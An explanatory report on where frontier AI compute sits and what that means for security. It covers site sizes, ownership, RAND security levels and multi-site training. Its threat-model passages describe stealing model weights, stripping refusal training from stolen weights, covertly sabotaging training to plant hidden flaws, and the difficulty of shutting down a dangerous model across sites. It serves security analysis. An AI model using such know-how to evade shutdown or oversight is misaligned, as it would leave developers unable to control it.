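# The geographic concentration of frontier AI compute and what it means for security

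## What is frontier compute, and what could go wrong at its sites?

Frontier compute consists of the AI chips that companies use to develop and run the most capable AI models, and the power, cooling and networks that keep those chips working. Much of it is in a small number of very large data centers, most of them in the United States, and their locations are public. This concentration affects how easily someone can steal a model, how much harm an attack on a building can do, whether a government can take control of the machines, and whether anyone could switch them off quickly if a model proved dangerous.

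### What stands at a site

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, treats several buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialized for AI. Such a group is a *site*, whether or not cables connect its buildings.

One example is Fairwater, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, which Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes. Its three buildings stand on 315 acres and together have 1.2 million square feet of floor space. They contain racks, which are metal cabinets a little taller than a person. Each rack holds 72 Nvidia chips, connected by links fast enough that software can treat the whole rack as one giant processor. Slower links join the racks into groups and the groups into a single cluster. Signals take longer to travel farther,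 even within a building, so Microsoft put the racks on two floors and connected each one to those above or below it as well as to its neighbors. Fairwater can put hundreds of thousands of chips to work on the same job, whereas an ordinary cloud data center runs thousands of small, unrelated jobs. A separate building, five football fields long, stores the data that the chips use and produce.

Packing chips so tightly makes them hard to cool. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of this type draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center without AI. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips, and the heat passes to water and then to the outside air. The last stage has to happen outdoors, and at Fairwater it takes 172 fans, each 20 feet across, along the sides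 of the building. Equipment of that size shows up on satellite images, which is the main reason nobody can keep a large site secret.

Electricity comes from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both. Diesel generators cover short outages, and the plans for one site that Amazon built for the developer Anthropic list 238 of them. Epoch AI estimates that generators at a gigawatt-scale site could reach the threshold for a major US air-pollution permit after only a few hours of running.

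In July 2025, about 3,000 workers from many different firms were on the construction site at Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI is the main user. Vetting all of them is hard, and any of them might hide a device in a wall or a cabinet. A finished site needs far fewer people: technicians, guards, and engineers who keep the power and cooling going. The researchers who design the models mostly work in distant cities and reach the chips over a network, which gives attackers a possible way in that a fence does not block.

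### From training to weights to inference

A language model starts as a very large set of more or less random numbers, called *weights*. During *training*, the chips process text in small pieces called tokens, predict the next token, compare the prediction with the right answer, and adjust the weights slightly. This cycle repeats trillions of times. Each chip does part of the work and must combine its results with the others', so a slow link or storage system delays the entire run. The software periodically saves a copy of the weights because a crash could otherwise erase weeks of computation. Further training then shapes the model's behavior, including its refusal of dangerous requests.

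Training a frontier model produces a set of files containing its weights. RAND, the American policy research organization, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that these files came to terabytes, and expected them to grow. That is a large download but very little data for a data center, since one Fairwater rack has 14 terabytes of shared memory.

To use the model, an operator loads its weights into the chips' memory. The chips then run a user's request through the weights and produce an answer token by token, which is called *inference*. Inference does not change the weights, so many racks and sites can serve customers at once if each has its own copy. Inference takes up a large part of frontier compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training.

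The number of sites is a poor measure of how many copies of a model's weights exist. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research on finished models, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. In a talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group on AI security, added researchers' laptops as a sixth. She said some weights were still stored there, though she expected developers to move them back into data centers (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*).

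### Why a thief wants the weights

A model's weights hold the combined result of the computation, data, and methods used to train it. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an inference cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Both models are long out of date, but weights are worth stealing because training a model costs so much more than running it. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the files.

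Thieves may also target a developer's know-how, such as its training methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. For a rival who has those, the method may be more valuable than the weights, because it improves every later model too. But methods are found in code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so the location of data centers has little effect on their security. The case for or against concentration therefore has to rest mainly on the weights and the machines.

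Theft of weights is also hard to notice, because the developer still has its own copy and its service runs as before. The theft is impossible to reverse, and Thiergart warned that the thief can remove the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

Chips, transformers, pipes and buildings cannot be copied, so anyone who takes or breaks them deprives the owner of their use, and the owner knows immediately. These physical assets are also much easier to reach than model weights. A thief who wants the weights must get into the part of the network that stores them and then get terabytes of data out, whereas a saboteur can attack a substation or a row of chillers in the open air. A state can get in more simply by sending police to the gate.

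### Four exposures, one developer

A hypothetical developer, Larch, rents three sites. It trains new models at the largest, which is in its home country. It answers users' requests from the other two, one at home and one abroad. Each site has a copy of Larch's current model.

*Theft.* A spy needs to steal only one of the three copies of Larch's model. If the foreign site is the least well guarded, the spy will go there, and Larch's heavy spending on the other two sites won't prevent the theft. Larch loses only the secrecy of its model, at least at first.

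*Sabotage.* An attacker who wrecked the cooling at the training site would cause a loss of availability. Work on the next model would stop, perhaps for months, but customers would hardly notice because the other two sites would keep answering them. A more patient attacker could instead tamper with the training data or the computation, so that the new model came out weak or with a hidden flaw even though every machine ran normally. Thiergart considered such slow, covert damage a serious threat in a close race between states, since the victim might waste months of computing before finding out.

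In a *seizure*, the government hosting the third site takes it over, along with some of Larch's computing capacity. If the weights are in the machines and their protections fail, the government also gets a copy of the model. RAND includes armed break-ins and military takeovers among its 38 routes to stealing weights. Larch's own government could take the other two sites, with or without a court order.

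*Emergency shutdown.* Larch discovers that its model is doing something dangerous and wants to stop it within the hour. Closing the training site is not enough, because the model is also answering requests at the other two. Larch has to stop all three, and if a spy took a copy last year, that copy will keep running elsewhere. A shutdown is a deliberate loss of availability, and the danger is that Larch can't carry it out.

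The first two exposures fit the traditional vocabulary of computer security. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strongest level of protection, is meant to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a developer's critical assets, which means keeping them secret, correct and usable. Seizure and shutdown also raise the question of who controls the site. A government could take over a site without leaking a file, corrupting a computation or interrupting the service, and Larch would still have lost control of it.

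A remedy for one risk can make others worse. Larch could protect itself against a blackout by opening a fourth site to serve its users, but that would give spies another site to target and leave one more to shut down in an emergency.

### The security levels

Discussions of AI security use a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. It runs from SL1 to SL5, and each level corresponds to a class of attack that a system should be able to withstand. The table follows RAND's definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce them.

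| Level | Attack it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups; also insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access |
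| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, with decades of state infrastructure behind them |

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can appear in more than one row. A leading intelligence agency can mount more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year but only a handful of the SL5 type, so the level a developer needs depends on how much a state wants its model. The wording is also more tentative at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. In 2024, RAND thought no one could yet build an SL5 system.

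In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with some well below. She based this on her dealings with the companies, which publish no such figures, and the estimate is now a year and a half old.

The scale has a more serious limit for questions about geography, because RAND designed it around the theft of weights and left out integrity and availability. A site could meet every SL4 measure and still shut down if someone cut its power line. The 2026 draft standard for SL5 covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, but a developer's "SL3" or "SL4" on the original scale does not indicate how well its sites would withstand sabotage, let alone government intervention.

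### Concentrated where, and in whose hands?

"Concentrated" AI compute can mean several things. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a paper from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, distinguishes between how much compute is located in a country, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, measured in *H100-equivalents* (units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip). This doesn't show how geographically concentrated the compute is, because the five companies could keep the same chips at five sites or five hundred. The number of owners matters a good deal to a government that wants to give them orders, but it has little effect on how much damage a storm or drone could do.

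AI developers do not always own the hardware they use, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, where OpenAI is the main user, and Amazon owns the chips that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana. SpaceX, which develops its own models, also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. An instruction to stop a model can therefore go to its developer or to the owner of the machines, and the two may have different reasons to obey.

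Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes virtually all advanced AI chips, according to Metavert's *Sovereign AI Infrastructure*. If its factories halted, existing sites would keep running, but an owner whose site had just burned down would be unable to buy replacement chips.

When an American company operates a data center abroad, both the host state and the United States can claim authority over it. According to *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which claim prevails in practice depends on enforcement power, existing agreements between states, and whether the company cooperates. In a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States, the paper found that American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by value of investment. These figures are rough because the dataset includes planned projects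 and data collection ended in 2024. Projects with no identifiable operator also made up 36% of the value, so the American share may be higher.

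## How concentrated is frontier compute, and where is it?

How concentrated AI compute is depends on whether you look at a site, a company or a country. At the end of 2025, the largest single site held about 3% of the world's AI compute, but about 40% of the compute that Anthropic was using. The United States had roughly 70% of the world total. Most figures of this kind come from Epoch AI, which estimates them from outside because owners disclose only part of what they build.

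### Estimating capacity from outside

Researchers at Epoch AI find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. In the images, they look for outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, estimates from these how much heat the equipment can remove. That gives them the site's *IT power*, the electrical capacity of its computing hardware, excluding cooling.

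The researchers then estimate the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the server need. If nobody has disclosed the chip type, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. Finally, they convert the number of chips into H100-equivalents using the manufacturers' figures for peak speed.

Permits and company statements provide a check. An air-quality permit, for instance, lists the generators and their capacity. For Abilene, the researchers had six sources, which put each building's total power at 139 to 190 megawatts, and they settled on 147.

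About 80% of the IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 700 and 1,400. Estimates of compute are even less certain when the chip type is a guess. Some early errors were larger, as when the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Estimating power from cooling equipment doesn't work at New Carlisle, because Amazon's standard buildings have no large fans outside.

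The database is also incomplete. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts are numerous and hard to find. Coverage has risen over the past year mainly because the researchers expanded the database from 13 sites to 99, so the increase isn't evidence that compute is becoming more concentrated.

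### The largest sites

In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI, now part of SpaceX, launched Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. The table below combines that calculation with Epoch AI's later revisions and projections.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | Built |
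| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | Built |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | Built |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | Built |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | Built |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 471,000 | Built |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 686,000 | Built |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | Built |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Built |
| Early 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1,824,000 | Projected |
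| Spring 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4,528,000 | Projected |
| Late 2028 | Stargate New Mexico | 5,104,000 | Projected |
| Late 2029 | Meta Hyperion | 5,240,000 | Projected |

The record rose almost fifteenfold from September 2024 to November 2026. That is just under four doublings in about 27 months, so the seven-month doubling time has held since the June calculation.

The table omits Meta's Prometheus, although Epoch AI's June figures put it in the lead twice, the second time in May with 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* now gives 419,000 for May, which would never have been a record. Meta put many of the chips in weatherproof tents, which looked complete from above before the gas power plants they needed were ready. In August, infrared drone video showed which tents were giving off heat.

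In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked the five largest sites as follows.

| Site | Owner of the chips | Listed users | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | SpaceX, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
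| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (likely) | 769,000 | 636 MW |

Even the "built" figures involve some guesswork. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, which account for 764,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* also counts the last two because earlier buildings took about seven months to get from a similar state to operation. At New Carlisle, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases the most recent 132,000 on a rule of thumb about how soon a building opens after its roof is finished. For Prometheus, evidence from August supports 536,000, and the rest assumes that two gas plants opened on schedule. The firmest large figure may be the 1,112,000 for Colossus 2 in June, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* compares SpaceX's stock-market filing with the cooling equipment and turbines at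 the site.

Projections deserve more caution. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Colossus 2 would lead in 2026 with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which was close to correct. It also forecast that Abilene would pass a gigawatt of total power in July 2026, which was about four months too early, and that all of Fairwater Wisconsin would be running by September 2027. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects that the whole site will be running in the second quarter of 2028.

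If the record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach nearly 9 million H100-equivalents by then, about twice what Epoch AI expects at Fairwater Wisconsin. The two larger projects in the table (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* and *Meta Hyperion*) come later and would also fall below the trend. A company could still announce something bigger or build faster, but current plans imply a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* had already projected that no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

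Sites' electricity use is growing more slowly than their computing capacity because newer chips do more computing per watt. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Comparing sites by power alone can therefore be misleading, since New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute.

The largest sites hold a modest share of the world's AI compute. Late in 2025, the 13 large American sites that Epoch AI then tracked had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered, or about 15%. At the end of that year, New Carlisle had 471,000, or about 3% of the 16 million that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates were in operation.

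The largest site's share of the world's AI compute is probably rising, but slowly. The record for compute at a single site has been doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year, while the world's total stock roughly tripled in 2025.

### One developer's set of sites

A developer cares less about its largest site's share of the world than about that site's share of its own compute. One way to summarize a whole set of sites is the *effective number of sites*. Take each site's share of the developer's compute, square it, add up the squares, and divide 1 by the total:

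N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer with three sites, has 50% of its compute at the first, 30% at the second and 20% at the third. The squares of these shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so N is about 2.6. Larch's compute is as concentrated as it would be across 2.6 equal sites. Three equal sites would give an N of 3. If Larch opened a tiny fourth site, N would barely change, which is the advantage of this measure over a simple count.

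No outsider knows all of a real developer's shares, but the largest share, s, is enough to bound N. The sum of the squared shares is at least s² and at most s, so N is between 1/s and 1/s².

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. New Carlisle's 471,000 would be 40% of the central estimate, and between 27% and 56% across the interval. At 40%, Anthropic's effective number of sites would be between 2.5 and 6.25.

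Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 each had about 280,000 of the 615,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceX's AI division used, or 45% apiece. That gives an effective number of about 2.4 sites, however the small remainder is split.

OpenAI's compute was more spread out. Its largest site was probably Fairwater Atlanta, whose 370,000 H100-equivalents would be 21% of OpenAI's 1.74 million. Microsoft also uses the site, so the actual percentage was probably lower. Abilene, where OpenAI is the only listed user, had 15% of OpenAI's compute.

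The same problem affects every site with more than one tenant. Dividing a site's capacity by one tenant's total compute gives an upper bound on the fraction of that tenant's compute located there, because other tenants use some of the chips. At Colossus 2, Anthropic shares the chips with a direct competitor, SpaceX, and with Cursor, which makes AI coding software. The terms that show each tenant's share are often secret.

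Outside forecasts that Epoch AI cites put Anthropic's capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Anthropic has only part of Colossus 2, but even all 1.25 gigawatts of the site would be 21% to 25% of that capacity. New Carlisle, which Anthropic is not known to share, would be 17% to 21%. A year earlier, New Carlisle had 626 megawatts of the 1.4 gigawatts that an OpenAI memo attributed to Anthropic, or about 45%. These comparisons are rough because the company totals may include cooling and the site figures do not, but the drop in New Carlisle's share is large.

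Anthropic's compute has become less concentrated because the company has rented from many places. It began renting all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX in 2026, and it probably also uses Lake Mariner, a former coal plant in New York State. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* projects that the site will grow from 59,000 H100-equivalents to 527,000 by early 2027. SpaceX's compute has become more concentrated, since most of its own work presumably depends on Colossus 2 now that Colossus 1 is rented out. OpenAI shows no clear trend. Abilene's share of OpenAI's power has risen from about 11% to perhaps 15%, but Fairwater Atlanta may have had a larger share than that a year ago.

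Lake Mariner also shows how many parties can be involved in providing a developer's compute. Fluidstack, a cloud company, leases the buildings, a separate entity called AI XPV Platform owns the chips, Google designed them, and Anthropic probably uses them. At Fairwater Atlanta, the data center company QTS built the facility, Microsoft rents it and owns the chips, and OpenAI likely trains models there, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore barely appear in a ranking of sites by owner.

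Google and Meta use only part of their AI compute for their frontier models. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but around half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and some of the rest ran recommendation systems. Meta also uses its chips to select posts and advertisements. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world total. The central estimates for the five add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. The 16 million figure is uncertain, and if the total was only 12 million, the five developers' share would be about half.

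This minority share is growing. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew even faster. Epoch AI illustrates that if the two started with 20% of the world's compute and grew a third faster than the world as a whole, they would have 40% after two and a half years. So compute is becoming more concentrated among a few developers, even as one of them, Anthropic, spreads its work over more sites.

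### Regions and power grids

Two sites 20 km apart count as separate, but a storm, a failed transmission line or a regional gas shortage can easily affect both. If Larch's two larger sites shared a vulnerable part of a grid, counting them as one would be more realistic. The shares would then be 80% and 20%, and the effective number would drop from 2.6 to 1.5.

Memphis is the clearest real case of regional concentration. Both Colossus sites are there, so SpaceX's effective number at the end of 2025 falls from 2.4 to about 1.2 when calculated by region. Together the two sites now have roughly 1.75 million H100-equivalents, about as much compute as OpenAI used worldwide a year ago.

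Abilene may soon overtake it. Oracle is preparing a second site for OpenAI 20 km from the first, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million H100-equivalents there. Microsoft is also building an expansion at Abilene, and in June Epoch AI expected it to reach 1.5 million in late 2027. Together with the existing million, these projects would put about 6 million H100-equivalents in one part of Texas, which the database lists under three labels.

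Competitors also build near each other. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* describes how the two companies' main campuses in New Albany, Ohio, face each other across Beech Road. Epoch AI researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park while examining satellite images of Prometheus. Google's sites at Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs are separate entries, but all three are in the Omaha area.

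Of the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, 15 are in Texas, seven each in Ohio and Virginia, and four each in Nebraska and Iowa. Site counts are a poor guide to capacity, since Tennessee has the largest site but is not among the top five states. Facilities at the same address also don't always share a power source. Colossus 2 gets electricity from gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, and different groups of tents at Prometheus depend on different gas plants.

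Some developers have deliberately spread out their compute. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Project Rainier, the group of Amazon sites built for Anthropic, spanned three states. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Georgia and Wisconsin are about 700 miles apart, which lets the company draw on different power supplies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI had seven Stargate sites under way in the United States in April 2026 (Epoch AI, *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*).

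Large developers are spreading their compute across more regions, which reduces what any one of them would lose in a regional failure. But places such as Abilene are attracting several huge projects, so a failure there could disable much more compute than before and affect several companies at once. There is no good measure of which effect is larger for frontier compute as a whole.

### The United States, China and everyone else

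Compute is most concentrated at the level of countries. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. If the remaining 15% belonged to a single country, the effective number of countries would still be less than 2.

The gap between the largest sites is wider than that between the national totals. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers as China places three*, counted three Chinese sites among the roughly 60 that Epoch AI was tracking in July. In November, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, examined one of the biggest, a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one of its three zones because the buildings there had too few cooling towers to house powerful AI chips. In the other two zones, they found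 four suitable buildings and judged that three were operating, partly from the colored "ghosts" that moving fan blades leave in satellite images.

Those three buildings contain about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye put this at 7% of Colossus 2, but it is about 5.5% of the larger figure for Colossus 2 from later that month. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

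Most of the difference comes from electrical capacity. Horinger's operating buildings have 170 megawatts of IT power, about 14% of Colossus 2's. They also provide less than half as much compute per megawatt. Huawei's main chip there has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, compared with about 2.5 times for the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply performance by production and estimate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia.

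China therefore has perhaps a fifth of America's compute, but its best-known large site has only about an eighteenth of the capacity of America's largest. The two ratios describe dates about a year apart, and Chinese sites are harder to find. Still, the ratios suggest that China has spread its compute over smaller sites, so losing any one of them would matter less to the country.

The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites is likely to grow. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI projects that the Horinger site in China will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, 3% of what it expects at Fairwater Wisconsin a few months later. The five largest planned sites in Epoch AI's November ranking by power are all American.

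Single sites elsewhere can already be larger than China's. In June, Epoch AI estimated that a site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had 280,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times Horinger's current capacity. It also projected that OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates would have 2 million by 2028, based on a plan that has since been revised. Epoch AI's site data cover the United States much better than other countries, so it is uncertain whether the American share of all AI compute is rising or falling.

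## Why are the sites so large, and can training be split between them?

Companies build huge sites mainly because the chips training a model have to exchange results constantly, which is easiest over short, fast links. One large site also needs fewer permits, grid connections and staff than several small ones. But a developer can split training between sites, and Google has done so since at least 2023. These sites are still large, and their owners connect them with their own fiber.

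### What draws chips together

A single training step can involve many millions of data transfers, according to OpenAI, and one late transfer can delay the whole job. Builders therefore make the links fast and keep them short. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the chips at Fairwater are linked at 800 gigabits per second, and calls the speed of light a key bottleneck.

Delays between chips hurt performance, so they also affect where companies put new buildings. Meta (2025) explained that its planned clusters had outgrown its existing campuses, even counting the vacant land next to them. It searched for extra sites close by and moved outward only until it had enough capacity.

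Companies also look for reliable grid power. Microsoft chose its Atlanta site partly because the local supply was reliable enough that it could skip backup generators and batteries for the AI chips. That saved money and construction time but left the chips dependent on the grid.

Splitting a project also adds permitting and hiring work. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* points out that each location has its own permit rules and needs its own skilled workers, and that fiber crossing state lines needs permits too. A single campus is also less risky if training methods change, because it can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that might need too much communication to be split.

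### What pushes them apart

Electricity is the main limit on a site's size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) calculated that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if trends continued, the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some locations could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work."

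Epoch AI describes several obstacles to powering very large sites. Grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 megawatts. Utilities hesitate to build expensive lines for an AI company that might go bankrupt. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Smaller sites could use capacity that already exists. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers that agreed to cut their use for 22 hours a year. Some builders still aim for one enormous campus. The developer Crusoe, for example, says its Wyoming site could grow to 10 gigawatts.

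Inference is easier to spread across sites than training because copies of a model don't need to communicate with each other. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate that training a model with 671 billion parameters (weights) sends roughly 100,000 times as much data between groups of chips as inference does. An operator can put inference close to users, but the benefit is small. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer of fiber, so a user 4,000 km away waits an extra 40 milliseconds for a round trip. That delay might matter in a spoken conversation, but it would hardly matter in a task that takes an AI agent an hour.

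Local opposition is a newer force. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Data centers lost 40 of those votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, also attributes them to a wish for local control.

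The politics may matter most in Texas, which has more of the sites in Epoch AI's database than any other state. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had urged the outgoing governor to halt data center projects until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). James Talarico, who won the Senate race, wants to end a state tax break for data centers, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion.

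Local opposition to data centers may concentrate compute rather than spread it out. A company that divides one project among four towns has to win over all of them, so it may prefer to expand a site it already has. It may also build near its competitors in the few places that still welcome data centers.

### One training step at two sites

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical developer, trains a trillion-parameter model at two sites. The simplest way to split the work is *data parallelism*, in which each site processes different text. One training step goes as follows.

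1. Both sites start with identical, complete copies of the weights.
2. Each site receives half of the step's text, called a batch.
3. Each site runs its half through the model and calculates a *gradient*, which contains one number for every weight and shows how to change that weight to improve the predictions.
4. The sites send each other their gradients and average them.
5. Both sites apply the same average, so their copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

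Only the gradients have to cross between the sites. Other methods divide the model itself, for instance by spreading one layer's calculations over many chips. The chips must then exchange data throughout each step, so developers normally use these methods only within a site.

At two bytes per number, a trillion-number gradient takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Sending it once over a 1-terabit-per-second link takes 16 seconds. If the computation takes 5 seconds and Larch doesn't overlap it with the sending, the chips are idle for 16 of every 21 seconds.

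Distance adds very little to this. A signal would take about 6 milliseconds to travel the 700 miles (1,130 km) between Microsoft's two Fairwater sites in a straight cable, and somewhat longer in practice because real cables follow less direct routes.

Larch's problem is therefore a lack of bandwidth, which money can fix. Meta can send 51.2 terabits per second through one pair of optical fibers. The links between regions of its AI network have capacities of 16 to 48 petabits per second (Meta, 2026), where a petabit is 1,000 terabits. By contrast, Epoch AI puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second.

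| Link | Speed | Time to send 2 TB once |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet upload | 60 megabits/s | 3 days |
| Larch's link | 1 terabit/s | 16 seconds |
| One of Meta's fiber pairs | 51.2 terabits/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Two regions in Meta's AI network | 16 petabits/s | 0.001 seconds |

Two fiber pairs would bring Larch's wait below 0.2 seconds per step. At Meta's highest speeds, the signal's travel time is longer than the time needed to transmit the data, because light covers only 200 km of fiber in a millisecond.

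### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI analyzed a much larger case, a 10-gigawatt training run. In its hypothetical design, a company builds data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects the data centers with 4,800 km of fiber.

The model has 72 trillion parameters, so each gradient the sites exchange is 144 terabytes. Larger batches reduce the number of exchanges, but increasing the batch size beyond a certain point adds little to learning. Epoch AI estimates that point at 1.1 billion tokens, and at that batch size training takes 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the sites must complete each step in about 5 seconds.

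Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second per step for the sites to exchange gradients, so the run takes at most 5% longer even if computation pauses during the exchange. With links of 6 petabits per second, sending the gradients takes about 0.19 seconds, and the distance adds 0.024 seconds. The fiber and switches cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers. The chips cost about another $150 billion.

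The calculation shows that distance and bandwidth don't rule out such a run, but practical obstacles remain. Epoch AI doubts that these particular plants would provide so much capacity, and every extra link adds another possible point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to fill the largest sites they can get and to turn to linked sites mainly for projects above 10 gigawatts. Even the smallest site in the design would draw more power than the operating buildings at Huawei's Horinger campus in China.

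### Exchanging results less often

Larch could also reduce the traffic. In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced *DiLoCo* (Distributed Low-Communication training), in which each site trains alone for many steps before comparing results with the others. After H steps, each site subtracts its current weights from those it started with. The software averages these differences over all M sites:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

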